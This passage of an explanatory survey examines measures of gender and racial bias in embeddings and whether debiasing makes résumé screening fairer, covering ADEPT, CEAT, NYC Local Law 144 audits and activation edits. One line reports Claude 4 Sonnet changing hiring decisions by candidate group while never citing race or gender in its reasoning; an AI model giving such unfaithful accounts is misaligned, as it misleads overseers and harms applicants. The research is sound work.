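|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.457 | 0.304 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.501 | 0.349 |
| 500,000 | 249 | 0.726 | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.385 |
| 1,000,000 | 499 | 0.724 | 0.705 | 0.513 | 0.395 |
| word2vec, for comparison | – | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |

Most of the gain came from increasing the number of sentences per word from about five to about 50, except for verbs, which kept improving beyond that. Part of the early gain may have come from relying less on a weaker method. When there were few sentences in total, some rare words had none, so the researchers gave the model those words alone.

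As the number of sentences grew, the best layer also tended to be a later one. Vectors in later layers vary more with context, so they need to be averaged over more sentences. ADEPT computes prototypes at every layer, and enough sentences for the early layers may be too few for the last.

These results support averaging as a way to represent a word's meaning, but they don't show that an average preserves a model's biases. Bommasani and colleagues say it is unclear what information is lost. They used only Wikipedia, so they didn't test whether another source would give different vectors.

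Unlike its source, ADEPT pools all of a group's sentences. Bommasani and colleagues used 20 sentences for every word in their bias tests, and their measures that use a group average gave each word the same weight. With that method, the king and queen problem can't arise if the words are matched. Pooling introduced the problem, and ADEPT partly corrected it by equalising the counts within pairs. The minimum of 30 would also be more useful in an average of words, because a badly estimated rare word would have as much influence as any other.

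### Four measures on the same vectors

Bommasani and colleagues then applied several bias measures to the vectors they had built. One is Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias. Two others compare a neutral word's distance from the male average with its distance from the female one, using Euclidean distance or cosine. The last is the average cosine between neutral words and all the group words, a version of the MAC score that Liang and colleagues used for religion. These are the results for gender, with professions as the neutral words:

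| Model | Direct bias | Difference in Euclidean distance | Difference in cosine | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.080 | 0.35 | 0.074 | 0.196 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.074 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 0.319 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 0.687 | 40.14 | 0.014 | 0.851 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.008 | 0.855 |

RoBERTa is the least biased of these models by three of the measures and the most biased by the fourth. GPT-2 is by far the most biased by Euclidean distance, but less biased than BERT by cosine. Bommasani and colleagues call the measures "dramatically inconsistent" and argue that no one can interpret the effect of debiasing without a reliable way to measure bias before and after.

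The way each measure works explains much of the disagreement. Like MAC, the average cosine doesn't compare the groups and mainly reflects how closely a model's vectors point in the same direction, so RoBERTa's 0.855 is weak evidence about gender bias. The Euclidean measure depends on the lengths of the vectors, and when the researchers rescaled all vectors to the same length, its ranking of the models reliably matched the cosine ranking. Direct bias assumes that one direction captures most of the difference between male and female words, but in most of the models the main direction explained less than 35% of the variation.

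After these corrections, the measures conflict less than the table suggests. The effect of length also matters for ADEPT, because its score depends on the scale of the vectors. The list of professions is also flawed, since it includes "dad", "waitress" and "congressman", which any good embedding should place closer to one gender.

The results also varied greatly from layer to layer, and the pattern depended on the measure. In the 12-layer BERT, the average cosine for gender rose until the second-to-last layer, while the Euclidean measure was highest near the first and last layers and the cosine difference hardly changed. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT had different patterns even though they were trained on the same text, so the training data alone doesn't determine the measured bias.

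### Sampling sentences instead of averaging them

An average gives one result and hides how much it depends on context. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, treat bias as a range of results instead. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) picks one sentence at random for each word, takes the word's vector from that sentence, and computes the WEAT effect size. It repeats this 10,000 times with different sentences, then combines the effect sizes *d*<sub>i</sub> into a weighted average:

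$$\mathrm{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Here *V*<sub>i</sub> is the variance within sample *i*, and *σ*²<sub>between</sub> is the variance between samples. Medical researchers use the same type of formula to combine trials whose true effects may differ.

The sentences come from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. Guo and Caliskan chose Reddit because earlier work had found social biases in its comments, and they acknowledge that the results will reflect the people who write there.

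They ran each test twice. In one version, they drew random sentences separately for each model. In the other, they used the same sentences for every model. These are the combined effects for the gender tests, with the separate random draw first:

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.27, 1.31 | 0.92, 0.41 | 0.19, 0.11 | 0.36, 0.34 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.41, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.23 | −0.01, −0.14 |
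| Science and arts | 0.33, 0.51 | −0.07, 0.17 | 0.26, 0.35 | −0.16, −0.05 |

Guo and Caliskan say that the two versions lead to low variance in the bias scores. That fairly describes some of the results, but BERT's career association fell by more than half and its science association changed direction. Too few samples can't explain these changes, because no effect changed by as much as 0.1 when the researchers reran the tests with 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. The two sets of BERT sentences must have differed systematically in a way the paper doesn't identify.

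Both of BERT's science results, −0.07 and 0.17, have p-values below 10<sup>−30</sup>. Such values mean little here because the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}}$$

which shrinks as the number of samples grows. A researcher can draw as many samples as a computer has time for, so almost any effect other than exactly zero will eventually be significant. Five of the paper's tests were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000. The p-value measures how precisely the researchers know the average for one collection of sentences, and another collection may have a different average.

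CEAT and averaging methods also produce effects on different scales. In the earlier WEAT example, every male name scored 0.02 and every female name 0.01, which gave the maximum effect size of 2. Now suppose each name's score also varies from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Averaging over many sentences removes this variation and still gives 2. Using one sentence per name leaves it in the denominator, and the typical effect falls to about

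$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.005^2+0.02^2}}\approx 0.49$$

The names' average associations are the same in both cases. This may partly explain why Guo and Caliskan found the least bias in GPT-2, whose vectors depend most on context, and the most in ELMo, whose vectors depend on it least. They suggest that words in highly contextual models carry fewer general stereotypes, but the same ranking could appear if the models had equal average stereotypes and different amounts of variation around them.

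The variation across sentences itself matters to developers, because a model that slightly favours men in every sentence could have the same prototypes as one that strongly favours men in some and women in others. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* makes a related objection to averaging before a statistical test, because 10 out of 20 and 2 out of 4 have the same average, but 10 out of 20 is better evidence. ADEPT could keep its definition of a prototype and report its bias score for many random subsets of the sentences, which would show how much the score depends on the sentences used.

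### Templates and the choice of vector

Templates such as "This is the ___" avoid differences in context by putting every word in the same sentence. If the templates carried no meaning, the choice of template wouldn't matter. Delobelle and colleagues tested this on BERT. They drew 20 random subsets of stereotypically male and female professions, measured the gender bias of each subset with 11 templates, and checked whether the same subsets came out as more biased with each template.

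The templates "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___" often disagreed about which subsets looked more biased. With the vector of the marker at the start of the sentence, which SEAT uses for BERT, their results had a correlation of −0.48, so a subset that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other. With only 20 subsets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.76 to −0.05, but it should have been close to 1 if both templates measured the same bias.

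Templates agreed much more when the researchers used the inserted word's vector instead of the marker's. The highest correlation between two different templates rose from 0.78 to 0.97. The marker's vector represents the whole sentence, so the template affects it more.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared six ways of getting a vector. Two use the marker, with or without a template. The other four use the word's own tokens, taking the first token in a template, the average of the tokens in a template, the average without a template, or an average over the first four layers. These four had correlations of 0.69 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.45 to 0.59 with the marker in a template.

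An earlier paper, Tan and Celis's *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), showed that results can differ widely depending on whether a test uses the vector for the sentence or the vector for the word. For the small BERT, with the same words and templates, the career and family effect was −0.74 with the sentence vector and 0.67 with the word vector. The science and arts effect was 0.11 with the sentence vector and 1.02 with the word vector.

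ADEPT averages the tokens of the word itself, which is one of the more consistent methods, but consistency doesn't establish accuracy. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) found that averaging a word's tokens over all hidden layers was the most sensitive method across the languages it tested. Sensitivity doesn't establish accuracy either, because a method that finds more bias may be detecting real bias that the others miss, or it may be overestimating the bias.

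### News, books, Reddit and templates

Natural sentences let in differences that templates keep out. Tan and Celis counted pronouns in four collections of text that researchers had used to train language models. They also counted how often the pronouns shared a sentence with jobs that are stereotypically male or female:

| Text | Male pronouns per female pronoun | Male pronouns: with male jobs, with female jobs | Female pronouns: with male jobs, with female jobs |
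|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Billion Word Benchmark (news) | 3.3 | 3.40%, 1.52% | 2.12%, 2.28% |
| BookCorpus (mostly fiction) | 1.4 | 0.51%, 0.24% | 0.32%, 0.28% |
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3.26%, 3.39% | 1.90%, 3.39% |
| WebText (sample of web pages) | 3.1 | 2.35%, 1.13% | 1.55%, 1.74% |

In the news text, about 5% of the sentences with a male pronoun also mention one of these jobs, compared with less than 1% in the books. BERT's vector for "he" depends on the other words in the sentence, so a male prototype built from news will contain more of whatever BERT associates with those jobs. In the news, male jobs are more than twice as common as female jobs around "he", but slightly less common than female jobs around "she". A model could therefore give "he" and "she" the same vector in any given sentence and still produce different prototypes from this text.

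The formula for unequal word counts also applies to this problem, with topics in place of pairs. If 30% of the sentences with "he" are about sport but only 10% of those with "she" are, the two averages differ in how much they reflect sport. Using the same number of sentences for both words, as ADEPT does, doesn't remove this difference.

Kaneko and Bollegala found 42,489 sentences with male words and 11,023 with female words in their news commentary, a ratio of nearly four to one. DPCE averages each word separately, so this imbalance doesn't change the words' weights in its bias loss. But the female averages come from fewer sentences, so they tend to be less accurate. Their random errors would be about twice as large as those of the male averages if the sentences were spread over the words in the same way and varied equally. DPCE also has a loss term that protects the original model by adding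 up changes over all sentences with attribute words. About four fifths of those sentences are male, so DPCE protects BERT's original representations more in male contexts than in female ones.

ADEPT reports 44,683 female sentences from the same news collection, four times as many as DPCE. Part of the gap may come from sentences with several attribute words. DPCE leaves these out, while ADEPT accepts them and may count the same sentence once for each listed word. The drawback of DPCE's rule is that it discards sentences such as "Her aunt and uncle moved to Leeds", in which both words of a pair have nearly the same context.

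BookCorpus has a more even balance of pronouns, and Yang and colleagues added it for their religion experiment because BERT had trained on it. Text the model trained on may be a good guide to what it learned, but novels rarely mention jobs, so they may show little about how the model treats people at work. Reddit has the advantage of size. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) used it for debiasing because it had many examples of every name on the list, and collected at least 24,000 sentences for each set of words. The researchers then measured the result with CEAT, which takes all its contexts from Reddit comments, as *Mind Your Bias* (2022) notes. The training comments came from a different year, but a method that works on Reddit comments from both 2018 and 2014 might still fail on news or job applications.

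Templates keep the context the same for every word, but the resulting sentences are ones people seldom write. Bommasani and colleagues object that models learn from meaningful sentences, so a model's behaviour on "This is the engineer" may not be typical. Templates also suit some kinds of words better than others, since "This is the ___" fits a noun but not a verb.

Whether a difference in context should count as bias depends on the purpose of the measurement. A deployed system will process real sentences, in which people write differently about men and women, and a measure based on templates could miss the consequences. But if the aim is to find out what the model adds, its effect has to be separated from that of the corpus. Otherwise, debiasing may teach the model to ignore a real difference in topic, such as whether a sentence is about sport.

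One compromise is to use each natural sentence twice, once with the male word and once with the female word. The two prototypes then come from identical contexts, and the word counts match. Liang and colleagues did this with religious words. It should work better for gender, since Görge and colleagues found gender words much easier to swap than religious ones. Researchers would still need to leave out sentences about pregnancy or a named man. They could then repeat the measurement on news, fiction and text from the system's own field. If the score still changed between these corpora, that would show that the difference in how the model treats the two words depends on the setting, which a single prototype would hide.

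## Résumé screening: whether closing the distance makes decisions fairer

Yang and colleagues list résumé filtering among the uses where fairness matters. But ADEPT's gender lists contain words such as "uncle" and "aunt", which few résumés include. The names, colleges, employers and clubs on a résumé can also suggest an applicant's sex or race. Closing the distance between the male and female prototypes helps applicants only if it also changes how the model uses those clues when it selects applicants for interviews.

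### Names as group markers

Görge and colleagues' criteria exclude personal names from word lists, even names typical of a group. That suits a list meant for general text, but on a résumé the name may be the clearest sign of the applicant's group. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan gave fictitious résumés names that suggested Black or white applicants, and callback rates differed substantially between the two groups. Researchers now test language models in the same way.

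Tan and Celis preferred names to group terms such as "European American" because May and colleagues had found that association tests gave significant results more often with names. That doesn't prove names are better markers of group, since a name can also suggest age, class or where someone's parents came from, and each of these could produce its own association.

Name lists also translate poorly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that the Spanish translation of WEAT had kept names such as "Amy", which are uncommon among Spanish speakers and sound upper-class. For a new test of bias against migrants, they took names from a study in which people had ranked names by social class, and kept those on which most raters agreed. They used "Brayan" and "Shirley" as migrant names, and "Joaquín" and "Agustina"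 as European Spanish ones. They argue that class and migration are closely correlated, but the raters had judged class, so a model could do badly on this test because of class prejudice alone.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) had better grounds for its list of Chilean surnames, because earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago had shown that certain surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. Elite surnames are often rare, so a model's output might reflect a name's unfamiliarity rather than its status. The study therefore compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones and with ten rare ones that had no class label.

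Even a well-checked list of names would be awkward to use in ADEPT. The method uses words with counterparts, such as "uncle" and "aunt", but no female name is the counterpart of "Kevin". ADEPT also collects its sentences from news commentary, where "Bill" may be a former president or a piece of legislation. Averaging the model's vectors over résumés that are identical except for the name would avoid both problems.

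### The groups in a hiring audit

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies which groups an employer must compare. According to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* adds that the rule covers tools that only screen applicants at an early stage, such as résumé filters.

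The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that applicants of unknown sex or race don't count towards these figures, but the employer must publish how many there were. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* lists separate calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them.

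The combinations can expose a bias that the other two calculations miss. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of four groups:

| Group | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60 | 1.00 |
| White women | 40 | 0.67 |
| Black men | 40 | 0.67 |
| Black women | 60 | 1.00 |

The tool selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are all exactly 1.

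Prototypes can hide the same pattern, because opposite leanings within a group cancel out in its average. A developer would need a prototype for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The federal reporting categories that the law adopts have two sexes and seven groups for race and ethnicity, which makes 14 combinations and 91 pairs to compare.

English has few words for combinations of race and gender. It has "aunt" for a woman but no everyday word for a Black woman, and phrases such as "black woman" tend to appear where a writer has a reason to mention race. Names can signal both race and gender, which is probably their greatest advantage here. But they can't cover every group, because one of the seven categories is "two or more races", which has no typical names.

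Tan and Celis used names in this way to test for bias against African American women, and concluded that it was worse than bias linked to race or gender alone. In the small BERT, 71% of the tests for combined groups found a significant stereotypical association, compared with 58% for race and 32% for gender. But in the other five contextual models, the share for combined groups was no higher than the share for race.

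An impact ratio also measures something different from a test with swapped names. Suppose a tool ignores names and selects everyone who has a certain certificate, which 30% of one group and 20% of another have. Swapping the names wouldn't change its decisions, but the second group's impact ratio would be 0.67. Removing group information from a model's vectors wouldn't change that ratio, because it results from the difference in how many people in each group have the certificate. No measure of embeddings can establish whether the certificate is a fair requirement.

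### Editing group averages inside a model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is the most direct test of whether changing group averages makes hiring decisions fairer. Karvonen and Marks took real information technology résumés from an existing collection, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They edited four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3) and tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models without editing them.

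Karvonen and Marks included an instruction against bias in every prompt. In a simple setting, all four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in their interview rates. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral's gap rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "Yes" or "No".

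The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and they persisted after the researchers removed the passages about diversity from Meta's description. This is hard to reconcile with a simple link between distance and decisions. In most embeddings, "engineer" is closer to men than to women. Nobody measured those distances in these models, but a developer who had found the usual stereotype in them might have wrongly predicted a bias towards men in technical jobs.

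To edit the models, Karvonen and Marks built group averages from a separate set of artificial prompts about decisions such as hiring and lending, in which names, pronouns or explicit descriptions identified the group. They averaged the model's vectors over every token in those prompts, not only the words that named the group. With *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub> for the two averages at one layer, and *σ* for the standard deviation of each coordinate, they calculated a direction *u* and used it to change each vector *v*:

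$$u=\frac{(r_+-r_-)/\sigma}{\left\|(r_+-r_-)/\sigma\right\|},\qquad v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

Each coordinate is divided by its own entry in *σ*, and the formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The number *b* is the midpoint between the two averages along *u*. If the white average is at 3 and the Black average is at 1, every vector moves to 2 along that direction and keeps its position in all the others. The researchers made this change for race and gender at every token and every layer.

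The method uses no neutral words. Without the division by *σ*, the edit would make the two averages equal, so ADEPT's score for them would be zero for any list of neutral words. With the division, some of the difference can remain. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 2) and *σ* is (1, 2), the edit reduces the difference to (−0.4, 0.8), about a third of its original length. Karvonen and Marks were trying to remove only the influence of race and gender on the decision, not every trace of them.

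On that measure, the edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It worked on real résumés even though the averages came from artificial prompts, which is a much harder test than most of the debiasing methods above have passed.

The edit also worked when a college was the only clue to a candidate's race. The researchers removed identifying details and added membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit largely removed this preference. The colleges also differ in prestige, and Morehouse is a men's college, so the original gap may have had several causes. Karvonen and Marks reasonably argue that race was one of them, because otherwise directions learned from a different dataset would not have reduced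 the gap so much.

The edit had side effects, which varied by model. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
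| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap the paper reports for any model in its main results is 12 points. Closing a gap of that size by raising one group to the level of the other increases the average by only 6 points, so doing this for both race and gender would add about 12. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient for some other reason. That added leniency would matter to an employer with few interview slots.

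The experiment covered Black and white candidates and men and women, but had no separate results for combinations such as Black women, so it wouldn't satisfy Local Law 144. The prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real screening system would normally have.

Reading a model's explanations cannot replace this kind of test. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's group changed, but race and gender never appeared in its reasoning.

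### Associations and decisions in 2026 models

Abdullah X tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and measured associations and decisions separately. To measure associations, the study gave each model only a surname and asked it to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, and among types of secondary school. To measure decisions, the study had the models score 192 invented candidates for jobs, academic places, research fellowships or legal aid, changing only the name.

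The models associated the elite surnames with high status. Seven of the eight gave them significantly more high-status points than common surnames, by 7 to 62 points. All eight gave them more than the rare surnames, so rarity can't explain the result.

Candidates' scores hardly changed with their surnames. In five models, the difference between elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the limit the study had set in advance for a negligible effect. The results for the other three were less certain, but the largest significant advantage for elite surnames was 0.095 standard deviations, in Llama 4 Maverick. Surnames had practically no effect on the decisions of Gemini, the model with the strongest association.

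Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. A correlation is also hard to detect when nearly all the decision effects are close to zero. The individual results are better evidence because they show that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions.

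These results don't show that closing the distance will never make decisions fairer. Each candidate came with four clear pieces of evidence, and most of the prompts included instructions for weighing them. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts, until they added details about the employer. The study's main results also combine hiring with the other three kinds of decision, and its associations come from the models' answers rather than their vectors.

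Qwen 3.7 Max reacted to names differently, scoring candidates lower with any surname than with none. The penalty was 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common names and 5.8 for rare ones. If the larger penalty for rare names is real, it could harm people from small minorities regardless of what the model associates with their group.

### Whether embedding measures predict bias in applications

ADEPT assumes that a lower bias score inside the model leads to less discrimination in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested a similar assumption about WEAT across hundreds of trained models. They made static word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased, either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or farther apart. They then built working systems from each embedding and measured how much worse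 they performed for one group than for another.

One system identified which person a pronoun referred to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, where a biased system may miss more of the abuse aimed at one group than at another.

The researchers found no correlation that held in all conditions. For pronouns, they found a moderate positive correlation when they used word2vec and none when they used fastText. For English hate speech, the correlation with the share of abuse detected was positive when they changed the vectors and negative when they changed the training text. For Spanish, they found no overall trend. They advise developers to test the application itself.

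In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues reply that this research used only WEAT as its internal measure. They also acknowledge that they can't say whether reducing bias in a model reduces discrimination. They are right about WEAT, and the experiments didn't include contextual models either. But their reply gives no reason to expect ADEPT's score to do better, and SEAT, one of the tests they use to evaluate ADEPT, is WEAT applied to sentences.

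*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) fills part of this gap by comparing bias measures across 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. One of the measures was CEAT, which estimates bias inside a model by sampling a word's vectors from many sentences. The researchers compared CEAT results with bias in two systems for detecting toxic text and in the toxicity and sentiment of text that the models wrote. For gender, the four correlations were between −0.12 and 0.21.

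The researchers suspected that the word lists were partly responsible, because CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words while most of the applications concerned toxicity. They replaced CEAT's lists with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from one of the application datasets. Of the nine correlations with toxicity measures across gender, race and religion, eight rose and one stayed the same. The correlation between gender bias measured by CEAT and gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the others were still not significant.

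Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, found an even sharper effect when they repeated the work on static embeddings. These are the correlations between WEAT and gender bias in the two tasks:

| Words used in WEAT | Pronoun task | Hate speech task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

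The word list drawn from the pronoun task contained the same jobs and pronouns that the system had to link. Katô and Miyao had also used an expanded version of that list to change the bias of the embeddings. The high correlations therefore show that WEAT can track a change to the words an application depends on, but not that it would predict bias for other jobs. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a performance gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun task. Matching the words helped little with hate speech, which may be because hate speech depends on the meaning of a whole tweet.

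*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) gives a similar warning about language models. An internal measure correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when the researchers computed the measure on a different dataset.

The application closest to résumé screening in this research is BiasInBios, in which a model predicts people's occupations from their online biographies. Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five language models for this task and compared their bias with several internal measures. Tan and Celis's version of WEAT, which uses the vector of the word itself, correlated strongly with bias in the task, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. With only five models, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so this is encouraging but limited evidence for measures that, like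 ADEPT's, use word vectors.

Realistic text may weaken internal measures too. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers that look for signs of bias in a model's vectors scored 1 on pairs of texts that differed only in the group, but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper suggests that this is one reason internal measures predict a system's behaviour so poorly.

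For models that developers prompt instead of retraining, the evidence points more towards a link between bias in the model and bias in its decisions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures for a model and for the tasks it was prompted to do, and found that bias can carry over from the model to the tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the earlier findings as mixed, and notes that the studies with stronger links mostly concern generated text rather than structured decisions such as hiring.

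A developer who wants an embedding score to be relevant to résumé screening should therefore build it from names, colleges and job titles that appear in résumés. ADEPT's formula would still be a poor fit, because its score ignores any extra distance that a group has from all the jobs equally. That extra distance matters in screening because an employer filling one job compares applicants with one another.

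### Equalising the answers instead of the vectors

Another approach is to train the model to give the same answer for every group and leave its vectors free to differ. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, from August 2026, does this with a method called HEIMAT. It makes sets of prompts that differ only in a group word, and collects the model's probabilities for the next or missing word. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the distribution for group *i* and there are *n* groups, the loss is

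$$L_{\text{JSD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_i\,\Big\|\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\right)$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*‖*q*) is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all possible words. For two groups, this is the same Jensen-Shannon divergence that ADEPT uses, but it compares the model's predictions and not its distances to neutral words.

This removes several choices that ADEPT requires, including the width *ρ*, the corpus and the rule for averaging vectors. It also compares the groups within each prompt, so a bias towards men in one sentence can't cancel a bias towards women in another. In hiring, it would detect a model that rated women lower for every job, because "Yes" would be less probable for a woman than for a man with the same résumé.

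However, a small loss can correspond to a large gap in interview rates. If a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.6 for one name and 0.5 for another, the divergence is only 0.007 bits. A developer might stop training at that value, even though a 10-point gap in interview rates is as large as most of the gaps Karvonen and Marks found. Reporting the gap itself would avoid this mistake.

HEIMAT reduced BERT's gender score on the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark from 58.0 to the ideal 50.0, and Llama 2's from 60.3 to 54.1. BERT's average on the GLUE language tests barely changed, from 79.2 to 79.1. The paper also reports that debiasing for gender and race helped with other kinds of bias, but while BERT's score for religion moved closer to 50, from 71.4 to 43.8, its score for age moved further away, from 55.2 to 63.2. The paper includes no test on hiring or any other decision about people.

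The paper says that HEIMAT needs no manually curated word lists. It still depends on many choices of words:

- Six templates combine a person, a description and a type of bias, such as "gender" or "race". The descriptions cover hobbies, professions and character, and language models supply most of the words.
- The groups come from the model's own five most probable answers to each prompt, so a group that the model rarely mentions may never enter the training.
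- Seven further templates ask the model for related words, including synonyms and opposites. "Female" has an obvious opposite, but "Muslim" doesn't, and the opposite of "black" may be a colour.

The researchers acknowledge that some associations, such as Christians with churches, are factual and harmless, and that their method doesn't distinguish these from prejudice. This is a serious problem for a general assistant but matters less for a résumé filter, because there is no reason for it to treat two candidates with the same qualifications differently.

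A hiring version could train on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and compare the probabilities of "Yes". The developer would then need no list of neutral words, but would still have to choose names that represent each combination of sex and race, and make separate pairs for colleges and clubs. The rest of the prompt would need as much care as the names, because a model trained on bare templates could pass a test on those templates and still favour one group once the prompt described a real employer.
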